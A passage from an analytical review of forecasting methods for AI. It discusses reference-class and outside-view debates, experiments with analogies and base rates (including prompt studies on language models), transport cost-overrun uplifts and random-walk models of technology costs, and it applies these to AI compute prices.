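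Even within a single precedent, such as nuclear technology, analysts are free to choose which part to compare with AI. The works in Hatz's review compare AI with the discovery of fission, the race for the bomb, the arms control treaties and the safety rules for power stations. Earlier works tended to draw on the 1940s, and more recent ones on later treaties and regulation. Hatz suggests that this shift follows AI's development, and that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

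Hatz nevertheless defends the nuclear comparison because many of its uses don't require close similarity. It supplies concepts such as deterrence and warnings from policies that failed, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss because governments once took similar ones seriously. This defense is convincing for the concepts and proposals, since neither involves a prediction. But the warnings do require similarity, because they predict that a past failure will recur. For example, Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, and one of the reviewed works concludes that secrets about powerful AI would leak too. That inference holds only if AI laboratories are vulnerable in the same way, so it depends on a shared cause, as other predictions from analogy do.

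A difference between two domains can be informative when someone traces its consequences. Several proposals would control advanced chips the way treaties control uranium, because both are physical and come from few suppliers. But chips aren't radioactive, which makes them harder to detect, and once someone publishes a trained model, others can copy it without manufacturing anything. These differences affect the control mechanism that the proposals borrow from the treaties.

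### Does the outside view end the argument?

The dispute over the outside view began over how far its evidence extends. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, accepted the experiments on planning. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished 1 day before it. They also said they had finished similar work 1 day before the deadline in the past. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had used this past record and ignored their plans for the essay.

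However, Yudkowsky objected to people using such results to dismiss arguments about AI. A user of the discussion forum LessWrong had rejected the idea of a technological singularity by classing it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the user said had never come true. Hanson had put AI in a class with about four past accelerations of growth, including farming and industry. He extrapolated from these to an economy that would double every week or two, and told readers to be wary of excuses for treating the next acceleration as an exception. Yudkowsky replied with a third class, major changes in how optimisation works, which contained the origin of life and the emergence of design by humans. That class suggested that anyone who expects things to continue roughly as before will be badly wrong. He pointed out that, whatever happened, one of the three could say afterwards that his class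 had been the right one.

His test for a legitimate outside view is whether the new case is like another draw from the same barrel. The new case should be as similar to the past cases as they are to each other, and the same criterion should have selected them all. Next month's essay passes this test, but self-improving AI fails because it differs from farming at least as much as farming differs from the evolution of animal brains. By this test, Hanson's extrapolation is an analogy, and the experiments on essays and Christmas shopping don't justify relying on it and ignoring other arguments.

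Hanson answered that he had spent years engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments and had not tried to end the conversation. He placed the inside and outside views on a continuum, with outside views using familiar, surface-level categories and inside views using deeper categories and longer chains of inference. He asked how well people had done in the past when reasoning with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving". Another commenter added that expecting a type of argument to be weak isn't the same as refusing to hear it. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't cut off debate, but maintained that he had done so in this post.

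The evidence supports Yudkowsky's main premise. Experiments in which people repeat a familiar task can't show that four accelerations spread over hundreds of millions of years are a better guide than a causal argument. But they also don't show that the causal argument is a good guide. Yudkowsky said he would use such reasoning only for weak, vague predictions, so Hanson's question about its past accuracy is still unanswered. The same question applies equally to Hanson's own method.

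### Borrowed credit

By 2021, people were using the term "outside view" for much more than reference class forecasting. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) listed the uses he had heard, which also included extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods by intuition, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting claims that sound like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive, which starts from estimates of the brain's computing power, appeared on both his outside-view and inside-view lists.

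Kokotajlo complained that all of these methods gained undeserved credibility from the research on reference class forecasting. For example, someone who suspects that AI researchers are too excited might push a forecast back by ten years and call this the outside view. The original research corrected bias by looking up how similar cases had turned out, whereas this forecaster relies on intuition to decide both which bias to correct and by how much. Kokotajlo recommended that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they mean.

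This argument has an empirical part and a logical part. Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved reference classes, but he was relying on memories of conversations, and several people replied that they had rarely met the confusion. So we don't know how common it is. The logical part doesn't depend on how common the confusion is. Evidence that past frequencies improve forecasts of project costs is not evidence for distrusting strange claims, even if both practices are sensible. Changing the vocabulary may not solve the problem. Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting".

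### The reply from forecasting tournaments

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, defended a broad use of the term "outside view" and offered the most substantial reply to the charge of reference class tennis. Participants in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments can also choose among many reference classes for any political event, with no clear rule for selecting one, yet reference classes were still useful there. Garfinkel took this as at least a little evidence that having many classes to choose from doesn't make the method useless, though he allowed that the problem might be far larger in other fields. He added that people who reason from detailed causal models of society often do badly, so an outside view can be quite unreliable and still be an improvement.

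The tournaments do show that skilled people can choose classes well under some conditions, including having many questions that resolve soon enough to be scored. Forecasters who keep choosing bad classes then get bad scores, and people can stop listening to them. No forecaster has a record on cases like extinction by 2070, and *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistics alone can't pick the class for this kind of individual case. Garfinkel's evidence therefore refutes the claim that free choice always ruins the method, but it gives little support to any particular class for superhuman AI.

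Freitas-Groff also responds to the charge of reference class tennis. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that laying them all out shows which ones a high or low estimate depends on. His results support the second point better than the first, because his plausibility weights are, as he says, partly intuitive.

Garfinkel gave an example of a reference class that he thought people had neglected. Some had argued that AI systems reached the intelligence of insects at about the time computers reached the computing power of insects, so human-level AI should arrive with human-level computing power. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already written in 1998 that AI reached approximately insect-level intelligence in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had also likened the robots of his day to insects. Garfinkel grouped the newer claim with these earlier impressions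 and concluded that it deserved more suspicion. Another commenter objected that Bostrom may have meant little more than "pretty dumb". Garfinkel accepted that this was possible, and that careful comparisons of machine and insect behaviour would make the old cases less relevant. Deciding which cases belonged in the class therefore required examining each one closely, which is inside-view reasoning.

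### Whether to ban the term

A later review of Kokotajlo's post on LessWrong praised its examples but rejected its ban on the term "outside view". The reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views extremely helpful and argued that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a word, since people also misuse "truth" and "entropy". On LessWrong, to "taboo" a word means to stop using it temporarily in order to recall what it stands for, and the reviewer thought Kokotajlo had turned this exercise into a permanent ban. The reviewer proposed that people say more specifically what they mean by "outside view" and ask others to do the same.

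The reviewer also reported that the slogan "taboo the outside view" had tended to make conversations worse. Kokotajlo replied that others had told him it helped. Both sides had only anecdotes about the ban's effects, and Kokotajlo suggested polling the community. He called the milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own.

A second reviewer kept the terms but dropped the claim to scientific backing. This reviewer defines outside-view reasoning as looking for patterns and inside-view reasoning as looking for mechanisms, and considers neither better in general. This answers the complaint about borrowed credibility without banning the term, but only if listeners understand it the same way, and people who remember it from Tetlock's research may not.

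## Experiments on forecasting with analogies and base rates

Garfinkel's defence of the outside view relied on forecasting tournaments, where people mostly choose their own methods. In an experiment, researchers tell some forecasters to use analogies or base rates and compare them with others who get no such instruction. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, the forecasting researchers Green and Armstrong (2004) looked for earlier tests of analogies and found only two. In one, 123 people estimated how long a computer assignment would take them. Those who first recalled similar tasks were less optimistic and were twice as likely to finish by the time they had predicted. In the other, a method for forecasting the sales of two products from past promotions did no better than an expert buyer.

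### Eight conflicts

Green and Armstrong then ran their own experiment, which they published in 2007. They suspected that people who forecast by analogy usually stop at the first case that supports what they already think. Their procedure, called structured analogies, therefore separates recalling cases from making the forecast:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the target situation and, if possible, lists its possible outcomes.
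2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes.
5. The administrator derives a forecast using a fixed rule. In the experiment, the forecast was the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

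For example, one expert considered a hostile bid for a telecommunications company and listed three analogies: a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The outcome of the bank takeover matched "the bid succeeds at about the price offered", so that became the forecast.

Green and Armstrong emailed experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising those that had already happened, and gave them three to six possible outcomes for each. These are the percentages of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets:

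| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgment | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications takeover | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
| Sports players' pay claim | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
| Investment in new plants | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
| New sales channel | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
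| Dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
| Nurses' pay claim | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average of the eight | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

The difference between 32% and 46% has a one-tailed p-value of 0.04, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.09. The sports players and the dam account for roughly three-quarters of the difference.

Green and Armstrong also did not assign experts to methods at random, which weakens the comparison. If they asked experts for analogies and the experts couldn't think of any, they counted those experts as unaided. These experts supplied 44 of the 106 unaided forecasts, including all eight about the dam. So for the dam conflict, the figures of 92% and 50% compare experts who could think of an analogy with experts who could not.

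A fairer comparison counts everyone they asked for analogies, including people who found none, and leaves out the takeover and the dam, which nobody forecast under the unaided instructions. On that basis, their tables give about 43% for analogies and 32% for unaided judgment. How they sorted the experts therefore doesn't explain the whole advantage, although the two groups may still have differed in other ways.

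Accuracy was 60% when the expert thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, compared with 39% in other cases. Experts in the first group already knew relevant cases, so the result doesn't show that asking someone for a second analogy would raise their accuracy to 60%. The 60% figure also comes from only 23 forecasts, so even if these were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 39% to 80%. General experience doesn't seem to explain the result, since experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

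Fixing the rule in advance seems to have helped. When the experts made their own predictions after rating their analogies, they were right 42% of the time. In the 22 cases where an expert's prediction contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time. Green and Armstrong also tried four rules that used all 210 analogies, which were right 39% or 40% of the time.

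In a wider comparison from the same research programme, role play forecast such conflicts more accurately than structured analogies did. When students acted out the roles of the parties, 62% of the resulting forecasts were right, compared with 45% for experts working alone with structured analogies and about a third for both game theorists and unaided experts. Role play is an inside-view method, since it works from the details of the case rather than from comparison with past cases.

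### Training in comparison classes

Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, ran much larger experiments in a series of tournaments that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants gave probabilities for questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes the first year's design. The team randomly assigned participants to probability training, scenario training or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, alone but with access to other people's forecasts, or in groups of about 15. Probability training taught people to consider comparison classes (another name for reference classes), extrapolate trends, average several estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. Scenario training taught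 them to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid overconfidence. Each course took an hour or less.

In the first year, probability training improved the average Brier score by 10%, from 0.42 to 0.38. (These scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, so a constant forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.) Trained forecasters also did better in each of the next three years, by 12%, 6% and 7%. The gain is real but modest. On yes-or-no questions, always giving the correct answer a probability of 54% would score 0.42, and always giving it 56% would score 0.38.

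Random assignment makes it likely that the training caused the improvement, though the analysis covered only people who had forecast on more than 30 questions, and training might have affected who answered that many. It is much less clear that comparison classes were responsible, because scenario training, which did not teach them, improved scores by 11% in the first year. The team merged the two courses from the second year on, so the later results can't separate their effects.

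In the fourth year, the team asked trained forecasters to tick which of ten principles they had used. Forecasts with comparison classes ticked had better scores than those with any other principle ticked. This is some evidence that comparison classes help, but the forecasters decided when to tick the box, which could have made the classes look more helpful than they were. Skilled people may have used comparison classes more often, or people may have used them mainly when a good class was easy to find. A similar problem probably explains why post-mortems (reviews of earlier forecasts) went with the worst scores, since people tend to write them after a forecast has gone wrong.

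### Base-rate prompts for language models

The effect of base rates is easier to isolate with language models, because researchers can ask the same model the same question and change only one instruction. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, did this with 100 yes-or-no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They gave four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) a plain control prompt and 37 variations on it.

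One variation asked how often similar events had happened in the past, then told the model to start from that base rate and adjust it for the particular case. Another asked for the event's frequency among similar cases. These are the changes in the Brier score (on the scale from 0 to 1) compared with the control prompt. Negative numbers mean better forecasts, and an asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts:

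| Prompt | Simple test | Main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency among similar cases | −0.019* | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.016* | −0.011 |
| Several reference classes | −0.009 | −0.004 |
| Analogies | −0.007 | −0.002 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.025* | +0.030* |

The models' average scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, so starting from the base rate improved accuracy by roughly 5–7%. Whether that gain is more than chance depends on the analysis. The simple test treats about 390 forecasts as independent, even though they cover only 100 questions. The main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and between models, shows no significant benefit from any prompt after correction. Before correction, its test statistics imply p-values of about 0.01 for the frequency prompt and 0.04 for the base-rate prompt, so a small benefit is plausible but not established.

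A second study used the same questions and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. Telling the models to start from the base rate and reason step by step made no difference to accuracy in the main analysis. None of the 18 longer prompts significantly improved accuracy, and one written by experienced forecasters reduced it.

These results measure the effect of instructing models to use a base rate. They don't show how much an accurate base rate would have helped, because the models had to produce each one themselves. Some models may have been using base rates already. The harm from the Bayesian prompt is surprising, because Bayesian reasoning normally starts from a prior probability, which is often a base rate. This prompt moved forecasts an average of 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the control, so it may have made the models overconfident. All the models date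 from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Investments, films and electronics

Experiments like these can show how a method affects accuracy on questions that resolve soon and have many precedents, but not how accurate the method would be for a technology without close precedents. Business forecasts are a somewhat closer test because they concern new ventures and products.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied private-equity investments and film revenues. For the investments, forming a reference class of analogies worked better than relying on a few that the decision maker already knew. To forecast film revenues, they combined reference class forecasting with case-based decision making, in which people judge a new case by the outcomes of similar past ones. This produced better forecasts than regression models. Both results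 support using past cases systematically, but investors and film studios have many earlier deals and releases to draw on.

Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics*, tested analogies on new technologies. They took 23 products that companies had launched in the United States before 1995, such as video recorders and fax machines, and used them to forecast yearly sales of 21 later ones, including digital cameras and smartphones. They used the Bass model, in which some people buy a product independently and others imitate earlier buyers:

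new buyers = (p + q × share of the market that has already bought) × people who have not yet bought

Here p measures independent buying and q measures imitation. A new product has no sales from which to estimate them, so the forecaster borrows values from older products. Goodwin and colleagues measured the average error in yearly sales as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales:

| Source of p and q | Average error |
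|---|---|
| Best single analogy, chosen in hindsight | 30% |
| Average of all 23 analogies | 53% |
| Five most similar products | 53% |
| Regression on product features | 54% |
| Three most similar products | 59% |
| Most similar product | 65% |
| One product chosen at random | 69% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics (two sources) | 69% and 103% |

Real forecasts would probably have been less accurate, because Goodwin and colleagues estimated the total size of each market from later sales. They also didn't test forecasts made without analogies. Earlier surveys of companies had reported errors of about 49% for new consumer products and, by Goodwin and colleagues' reading, about 60% for products that were new to the world. It is therefore unclear whether analogies helped.

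The most similar product did not predict significantly better than one chosen at random. Averaging several products helped, but most of the benefit came from the first five or six, even when Goodwin and colleagues picked them at random. This differs from the experiment on conflicts, where using each expert's closest analogy beat pooling all their analogies, possibly because the experts judged similarity from their knowledge of each case, whereas Goodwin and colleagues calculated it from 13 features, such as portability and price, without giving more weight to the ones that mattered for sales. Their regressions suggested that some features did matter, so the irrelevant ones may have cancelled them out.

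Narrowing the reference class to a product category would not have helped forecasters much either. Goodwin and colleagues examined 54 products launched between 1815 and 1991, in five groups that included farm equipment, medical equipment and consumer electronics. After allowing for launch date, market size and the length of the sales record, they found no significant difference in p or q between the groups.

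Averaging also can't remove an error that all the past cases share. Values of q were higher for products launched after 1995, perhaps because the internet strengthened word of mouth or because prices fell faster. The regression forecasts underestimated q by an average of 0.26, a large error given that q was below 1 for every product in the study. Nobody could have measured this change in 1995, even with data on more of the earlier products.

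## Testing the method on past projects and technologies

Goodwin and colleagues had data on a few dozen products. Builders of roads and railways have left records of hundreds of finished projects, and researchers have compiled yearly costs for dozens of technologies. Researchers can use records like these to run a hindcast, which is a forecast for a past date that uses only earlier data and is then scored against what happened. British transport planners have also used reference classes in real appraisals since 2004, and later data offer some check on their figures.

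### From overruns to uplifts

In 2003 the British Treasury told project appraisers to correct their estimates for optimism, using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg to work out the corrections. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg 2004) defines a cost overrun as the final cost minus the budget at the decision to build, adjusted for inflation and expressed as a percentage of that budget. Flyvbjerg had cost data for 353 projects. He rejected 85 because the data were poor and, of the rest, kept the 252 in Europe or North America.

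He then turned the distribution of overruns into a table of uplifts, which are percentages that planners add to a budget. If the department accepts a 20% risk of exceeding the budget, it adds the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within. For roads this is 32%, so a £100 million motorway gets a budget of £132 million. If it accepts a 50% risk, it adds the median overrun of 15%. The rail uplifts are 57% and 40%. (Flyvbjerg's example of a £300 million metro contains a slip. An uplift of 57% gives £471 million, but he printed £504 million, which is the figure for a 10% risk.)

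The choice of class was partly a judgment. Flyvbjerg had no usable data on bicycle paths or bus lanes and put them with roads because he thought the risks were similar. Only 3 of his 46 rail projects were British. He found no significant difference between British and foreign rail projects (p = 0.88), but he acknowledged that a test with only three British cases could miss a large difference. His better argument, based on shared causes, was that the same international contractors build railways in Britain and the other countries and face much the same risks.

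The sample also included only projects whose data Flyvbjerg could get. Managers of projects that went badly over budget have a reason to keep their figures private, so he concluded that his uplifts were probably too low. He did not adjust them because any correction would have been a guess, which the method was meant to avoid.

### How the uplifts held up

In a large early check, *Optimism Bias Study*, by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, compared estimated and final costs for 2,050 recent projects at Network Rail, which runs the British rail network. Official guidance at the time recommended adding 66% to the first cost estimate and 50% to the estimate at the next stage, the feasibility study. De Reyck and colleagues recommended 64% at both stages, so the first official uplift was about right and the second was too low. Network Rail had typically added 60% and 40% in its own budgets,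 and final costs exceeded these uplifted estimates by an average of only 3% and 17%. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* concluded that existing uplifts and contingencies gave reasonably accurate estimates, with an average escalation of 7% across the stages.

This is good evidence that adding a percentage from past projects can remove most of the average error. But the official rail uplifts came from an earlier study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald, so this isn't a test of Flyvbjerg's own figures. Most Network Rail projects are also small maintenance and improvement jobs. And an average can be right even if the ranges are wrong, so these results don't show whether an uplift meant to be enough for 80% of projects would have been.

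The consultancy Oxford Global Projects later expanded Flyvbjerg's database for the department, in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020). These are the overruns in the two versions, measured from the decision to build:

| Class | Projects, 2004 | Median | 80th percentile | Projects, 2020 | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
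| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 117 | 20% | 62% |

If the larger sample is representative, a road budget with the 2004 uplift of 32% had a more than 20% chance of being too low. The median rail uplift was too high and would have covered well over half of the projects instead of half. The 80th percentiles for rail and for bridges and tunnels changed little. However, the two samples overlap, so this is not an independent test, and they define overruns differently. Oxford Global Projects removed contingency allowances from the original estimates, which makes overruns larger, while Flyvbjerg didn't know how much contingency his budgets contained.

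The department asked De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues to review the update. In *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research* (2021), they found the analysis rigorous on the whole but asked for two further tests. They wanted the uplifts estimated from some of the projects and checked on the rest, and the predictions compared with what projects had cost since 2004. Oxford Global Projects had claimed that reference class forecasting has outperformed conventional estimates, citing studies of a hydropower dam, 420 Turkish buildings and two small samples of offshore wind farms. Those studies support the claim, but they can't show whether the British uplifts were calibrated.

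The review also shows that an uplift is easy to misread. For roads at the decision to build, the department recommended an uplift of 3%, while the average overrun in the new data was 22%. For rail the figures were 4% and 30%. De Reyck and colleagues thought this was probably because planners apply the department's late-stage uplifts to an estimate that already includes an allowance for risk, while Oxford Global Projects measured overruns from one that doesn't. Someone who applied the 3% to an estimate without that allowance would badly underestimate the cost of a road.

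Uplifts can also change the costs they predict. Flyvbjerg warned in 2004 that managers might control costs less tightly if they knew a larger budget was available. TransportXtra's *Treasury rethinks optimism bias amid fears it fuels cost increases* (2011) reported that the government had come to share that concern. If managers spend the extra money because it is there, the forecast looks accurate but has caused part of the overrun. De Reyck and colleagues therefore advised against adding uplifts to the budgets of individual projects. They preferred to use the higher estimate to check whether a project would still be worthwhile, and to hold contingency funds centrally for many projects.

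Planners can also find reasons to shrink an uplift. On HS2, a British high-speed railway, the government started from the highest suggested value and reduced it step by step as it mapped individual risks and worked to mitigate them. An LSE blog post argued that this made the estimate optimistic again. Flyvbjerg had advised planners to reduce uplifts only on firm evidence, because overruns had shown no sign of falling in 70 years. Anyone who adjusts a base rate for AI using a list of reasons why AI is different faces the same temptation.

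### IT projects and the trouble with averages

Oxford Global Projects also compiled overruns for 5,303 IT projects. The median overrun was 0%, the 80th percentile was 50% and the mean was 42%, after leaving out the lowest and highest 5% of projects.

Projects between the 5th and 50th percentiles had overruns of zero or less, and those between the 50th and 80th had overruns of at most 50%. For the mean to reach 42%, the projects between the 80th and 95th percentiles must have gone over budget by an average of at least about 150%. This calculation excludes the worst 5% of projects. Distributions like this are called fat-tailed because extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution.

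The mean is a poor guide to a single project from such a distribution. In an invented example, 95 of every 100 projects finish on budget, four cost twice their budget and one costs twenty times its budget. The mean overrun is 23%, but no project has an overrun close to that. The mean also varies widely between samples. A random sample of 50 projects has about a 60% chance of containing no twentyfold case, and its mean overrun will then typically be about 4%. A single twentyfold case adds 38 percentage points to the sample mean. If an analyst leaves out the 5% of projects with the highest overruns and the 5% with the lowest, the mean is zero.

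De Reyck and colleagues objected to this kind of trimming because extreme past results are evidence of extreme future ones. They still recommended the mean over the median for setting contingencies. The mean is suitable for budgeting the total cost of many projects, but estimating it well requires a very large sample when the distribution has a fat tail. For a single project, several percentiles and the worst known cases are more useful.

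Narrowing the class to the 171 British IT projects lowers the estimate a great deal, to a trimmed mean overrun of 9% and an 80th percentile of 30%. British projects may be better, or the sample may happen to contain few disasters. Older British guidance recommended an uplift of up to 200% for IT. De Reyck and colleagues doubted that this was still accurate, if it ever had been, because the mean overrun in the new data was only 69% even when measured from the earliest business case.

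### Two laws of technological progress

Overruns measure the error in people's plans. For technologies, researchers can instead test whether past costs predict later ones, using either of two simple rules. Moore's law originally concerned the number of transistors on a chip, but in its general form, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

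In 2013, Nagy and colleagues compared these and other rules by using them to forecast past costs. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that Moore's and Wright's laws roughly tied for first place. A near-tie is to be expected when production grows exponentially, because the two laws then give the same forecast. Nagy and colleagues also found that production of most of the technologies grew roughly exponentially for long periods.

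Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when production growth changes pace. Suppose a technology's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which has been doubling every year. Both laws then predict that the cost will fall by 20% a year, to about 11% of today's level after ten years. If doubling starts to take two years, Moore's law still gives 11%, but Wright's law gives 33%. A near tie on data from periods of steady growth is therefore little help in choosing between them for AI, where spending on chips has been growing fast but may not keep doing so.

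### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond concentrated on Moore's law and asked how wrong its forecasts tend to be. They collected costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. They modelled the natural logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K. For solar panels, μ is −0.10, a fall of about 10% a year, and K is 0.15.

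The more familiar approach is to fit a straight line through the logarithms of past prices and extend it. If this year's price is 30% above the line, this method predicts a return to the line. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so the forecast starts from this year's price and applies the average change. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

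A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive each year and accumulate, which contributes a variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from a limited record. With m past yearly changes, the estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and the forecaster repeats the same error in each of the τ years, so the variance it contributes is τ² times as large. Adding the two gives

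variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K = 0.15, as for solar panels, and a forecaster uses ten past changes to look ten years ahead. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/10) = 0.0225 × 20 = 0.45, and the standard deviation is about 0.67. Since e^0.67 is about 1.96, one standard deviation is a factor of about 2 either way. If the price drifts as solar panel prices did, the central forecast is 37% of today's price, and the range is roughly 19% to 72%. Half of the variance comes from not knowing the drift. The other half comes from ten years of future shocks, so one standard deviation would be a factor of 1.6 even with an endless record of past prices.

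### The correction for autocorrelation

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts for every technology from every possible past year. Each time, they used only the six most recent yearly costs (m = 5) and forecast each later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Some technologies are much more volatile than others, so they divided each error by the K estimated at the time. This let them pool errors from technologies as different as hard disks and milk.

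The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In their corrected model, each year's shock includes a fraction θ of the previous year's fresh shock, and the variance becomes

K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

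They found that θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors. For the example with K = 0.15 and m = 10, the correction raises the ten-year standard deviation from 0.67 to 0.89:

| Years ahead | Simple formula | As a factor | Corrected for autocorrelation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 2.0 | 0.89 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 3.2 | 1.56 | 4.7 |

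The correction is partly ad hoc. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it fitted the forecast errors, but when they estimated θ directly from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25. They say that such short records give poor estimates of θ. The higher value could also be compensating for other errors in the model, such as changes in the drift. Still, they adjusted only one number for all technologies and horizons, and a single number might not have worked. With θ = 0.63, both the size and the distribution of the pooled errors were close to what the model predicted.

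A more serious concern is how they selected the technologies. They dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the past couldn't have known which technologies those would be. The results therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and probably understate the risk that a promising one stops improving.

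Farmer and Lafond used the model to forecast solar panel prices from 33 yearly changes. Their central forecast was that the price would fall by about 82% between 2013 and 2030. The model also gave a 5% chance that the price wouldn't fall at all, a probability that extending a straight line by hand doesn't provide.

### Widening a forecast of AI compute prices

The same method can put error bars on forecasts of the price of AI compute. Suppose a forecaster has six yearly prices (also invented) for a fixed amount of compute, and they have fallen by about 30% a year, a drift of −0.35. The fall has been smooth, so the estimate of K is only 0.10. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.32 for a forecast five years ahead. The central forecast is 17% of today's price, and one standard deviation either way gives a range from 13% to 24%.

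That range is too narrow, because five changes are not enough to estimate K. If the shocks are normal and independent, a 95% confidence interval for K runs from about 0.06 to 0.29. Other technologies suggest a value near the top of that interval. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were also more volatile, and the line they fitted gives a K of about 0.29 for a drift of −0.35. Laser diodes, with a drift of −0.36, had a K of 0.29. Using 0.29 and correcting for autocorrelation raises the standard deviation to 1.17, which is equivalent to a factor of 3.2 in price. The range becomes 5% to 56% of today's price, with the same central forecast.

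This borrows more than Farmer and Lafond did for solar panels, where they took only θ from other technologies and estimated K from the panels' own long record. The forecaster with only six prices has to borrow something, and partial pooling would put K somewhere between 0.10 and 0.29. The class is also less relevant than its size suggests, because 39 of its 53 technologies are chemicals and only four are hardware, by Farmer and Lafond's classification.

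AI compute may also violate the model's assumption that the product stays the same. Farmer and Lafond acknowledged that some of the products they studied, such as television sets, improved greatly. A dollar may buy more FLOP on a new AI chip partly because the chip performs each one at lower numerical precision, and algorithmic progress changes what a FLOP can achieve. Forecasting the price per FLOP is therefore not the same as forecasting the price of a given level of performance.

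The model also assumes a constant drift, with no role for investment. If Wright's law is nearer the truth, cheaper compute attracts spending, which raises production and lowers the cost further. This loop would weaken if investors lost interest. In a shortage, buyers bidding for the same chips could push prices up for several years even while manufacturing costs kept falling. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors include the effects of past changes in trend, but only changes as large and as frequent as those in these 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond also cite studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long spans, so its drift may not have been constant even in the past.

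The wider range is therefore better treated as a minimum. It allows for ordinary volatility and a short record but not for a change in the investment trend, so a forecaster who expects one should widen the range further.

### Accuracy by forecasting method

While Farmer and Lafond tested one method on many technologies, retrospective studies compare the accuracy of published forecasts made with different methods. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) cites a 2012 study by Mullins, which found that short-term technology forecasts were generally more accurate than long-term ones, and that quantitative forecasts were generally more accurate than qualitative ones.

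The first finding is what we would expect from a random walk. The second is harder to interpret because forecasters tend to use quantitative methods when they have good data, and quantities with good data may be easier to forecast by any method. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades. This is a bad result for expert opinion, but it covers only one technology, which they chose as an illustration.

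Trend extrapolation has had at least one well-known success in AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onward. In 1995 they correctly predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997. The paper calls this an exception and says that most earlier forecasts of AI were not very effective, perhaps because their targets were much vaguer than a chess rating.

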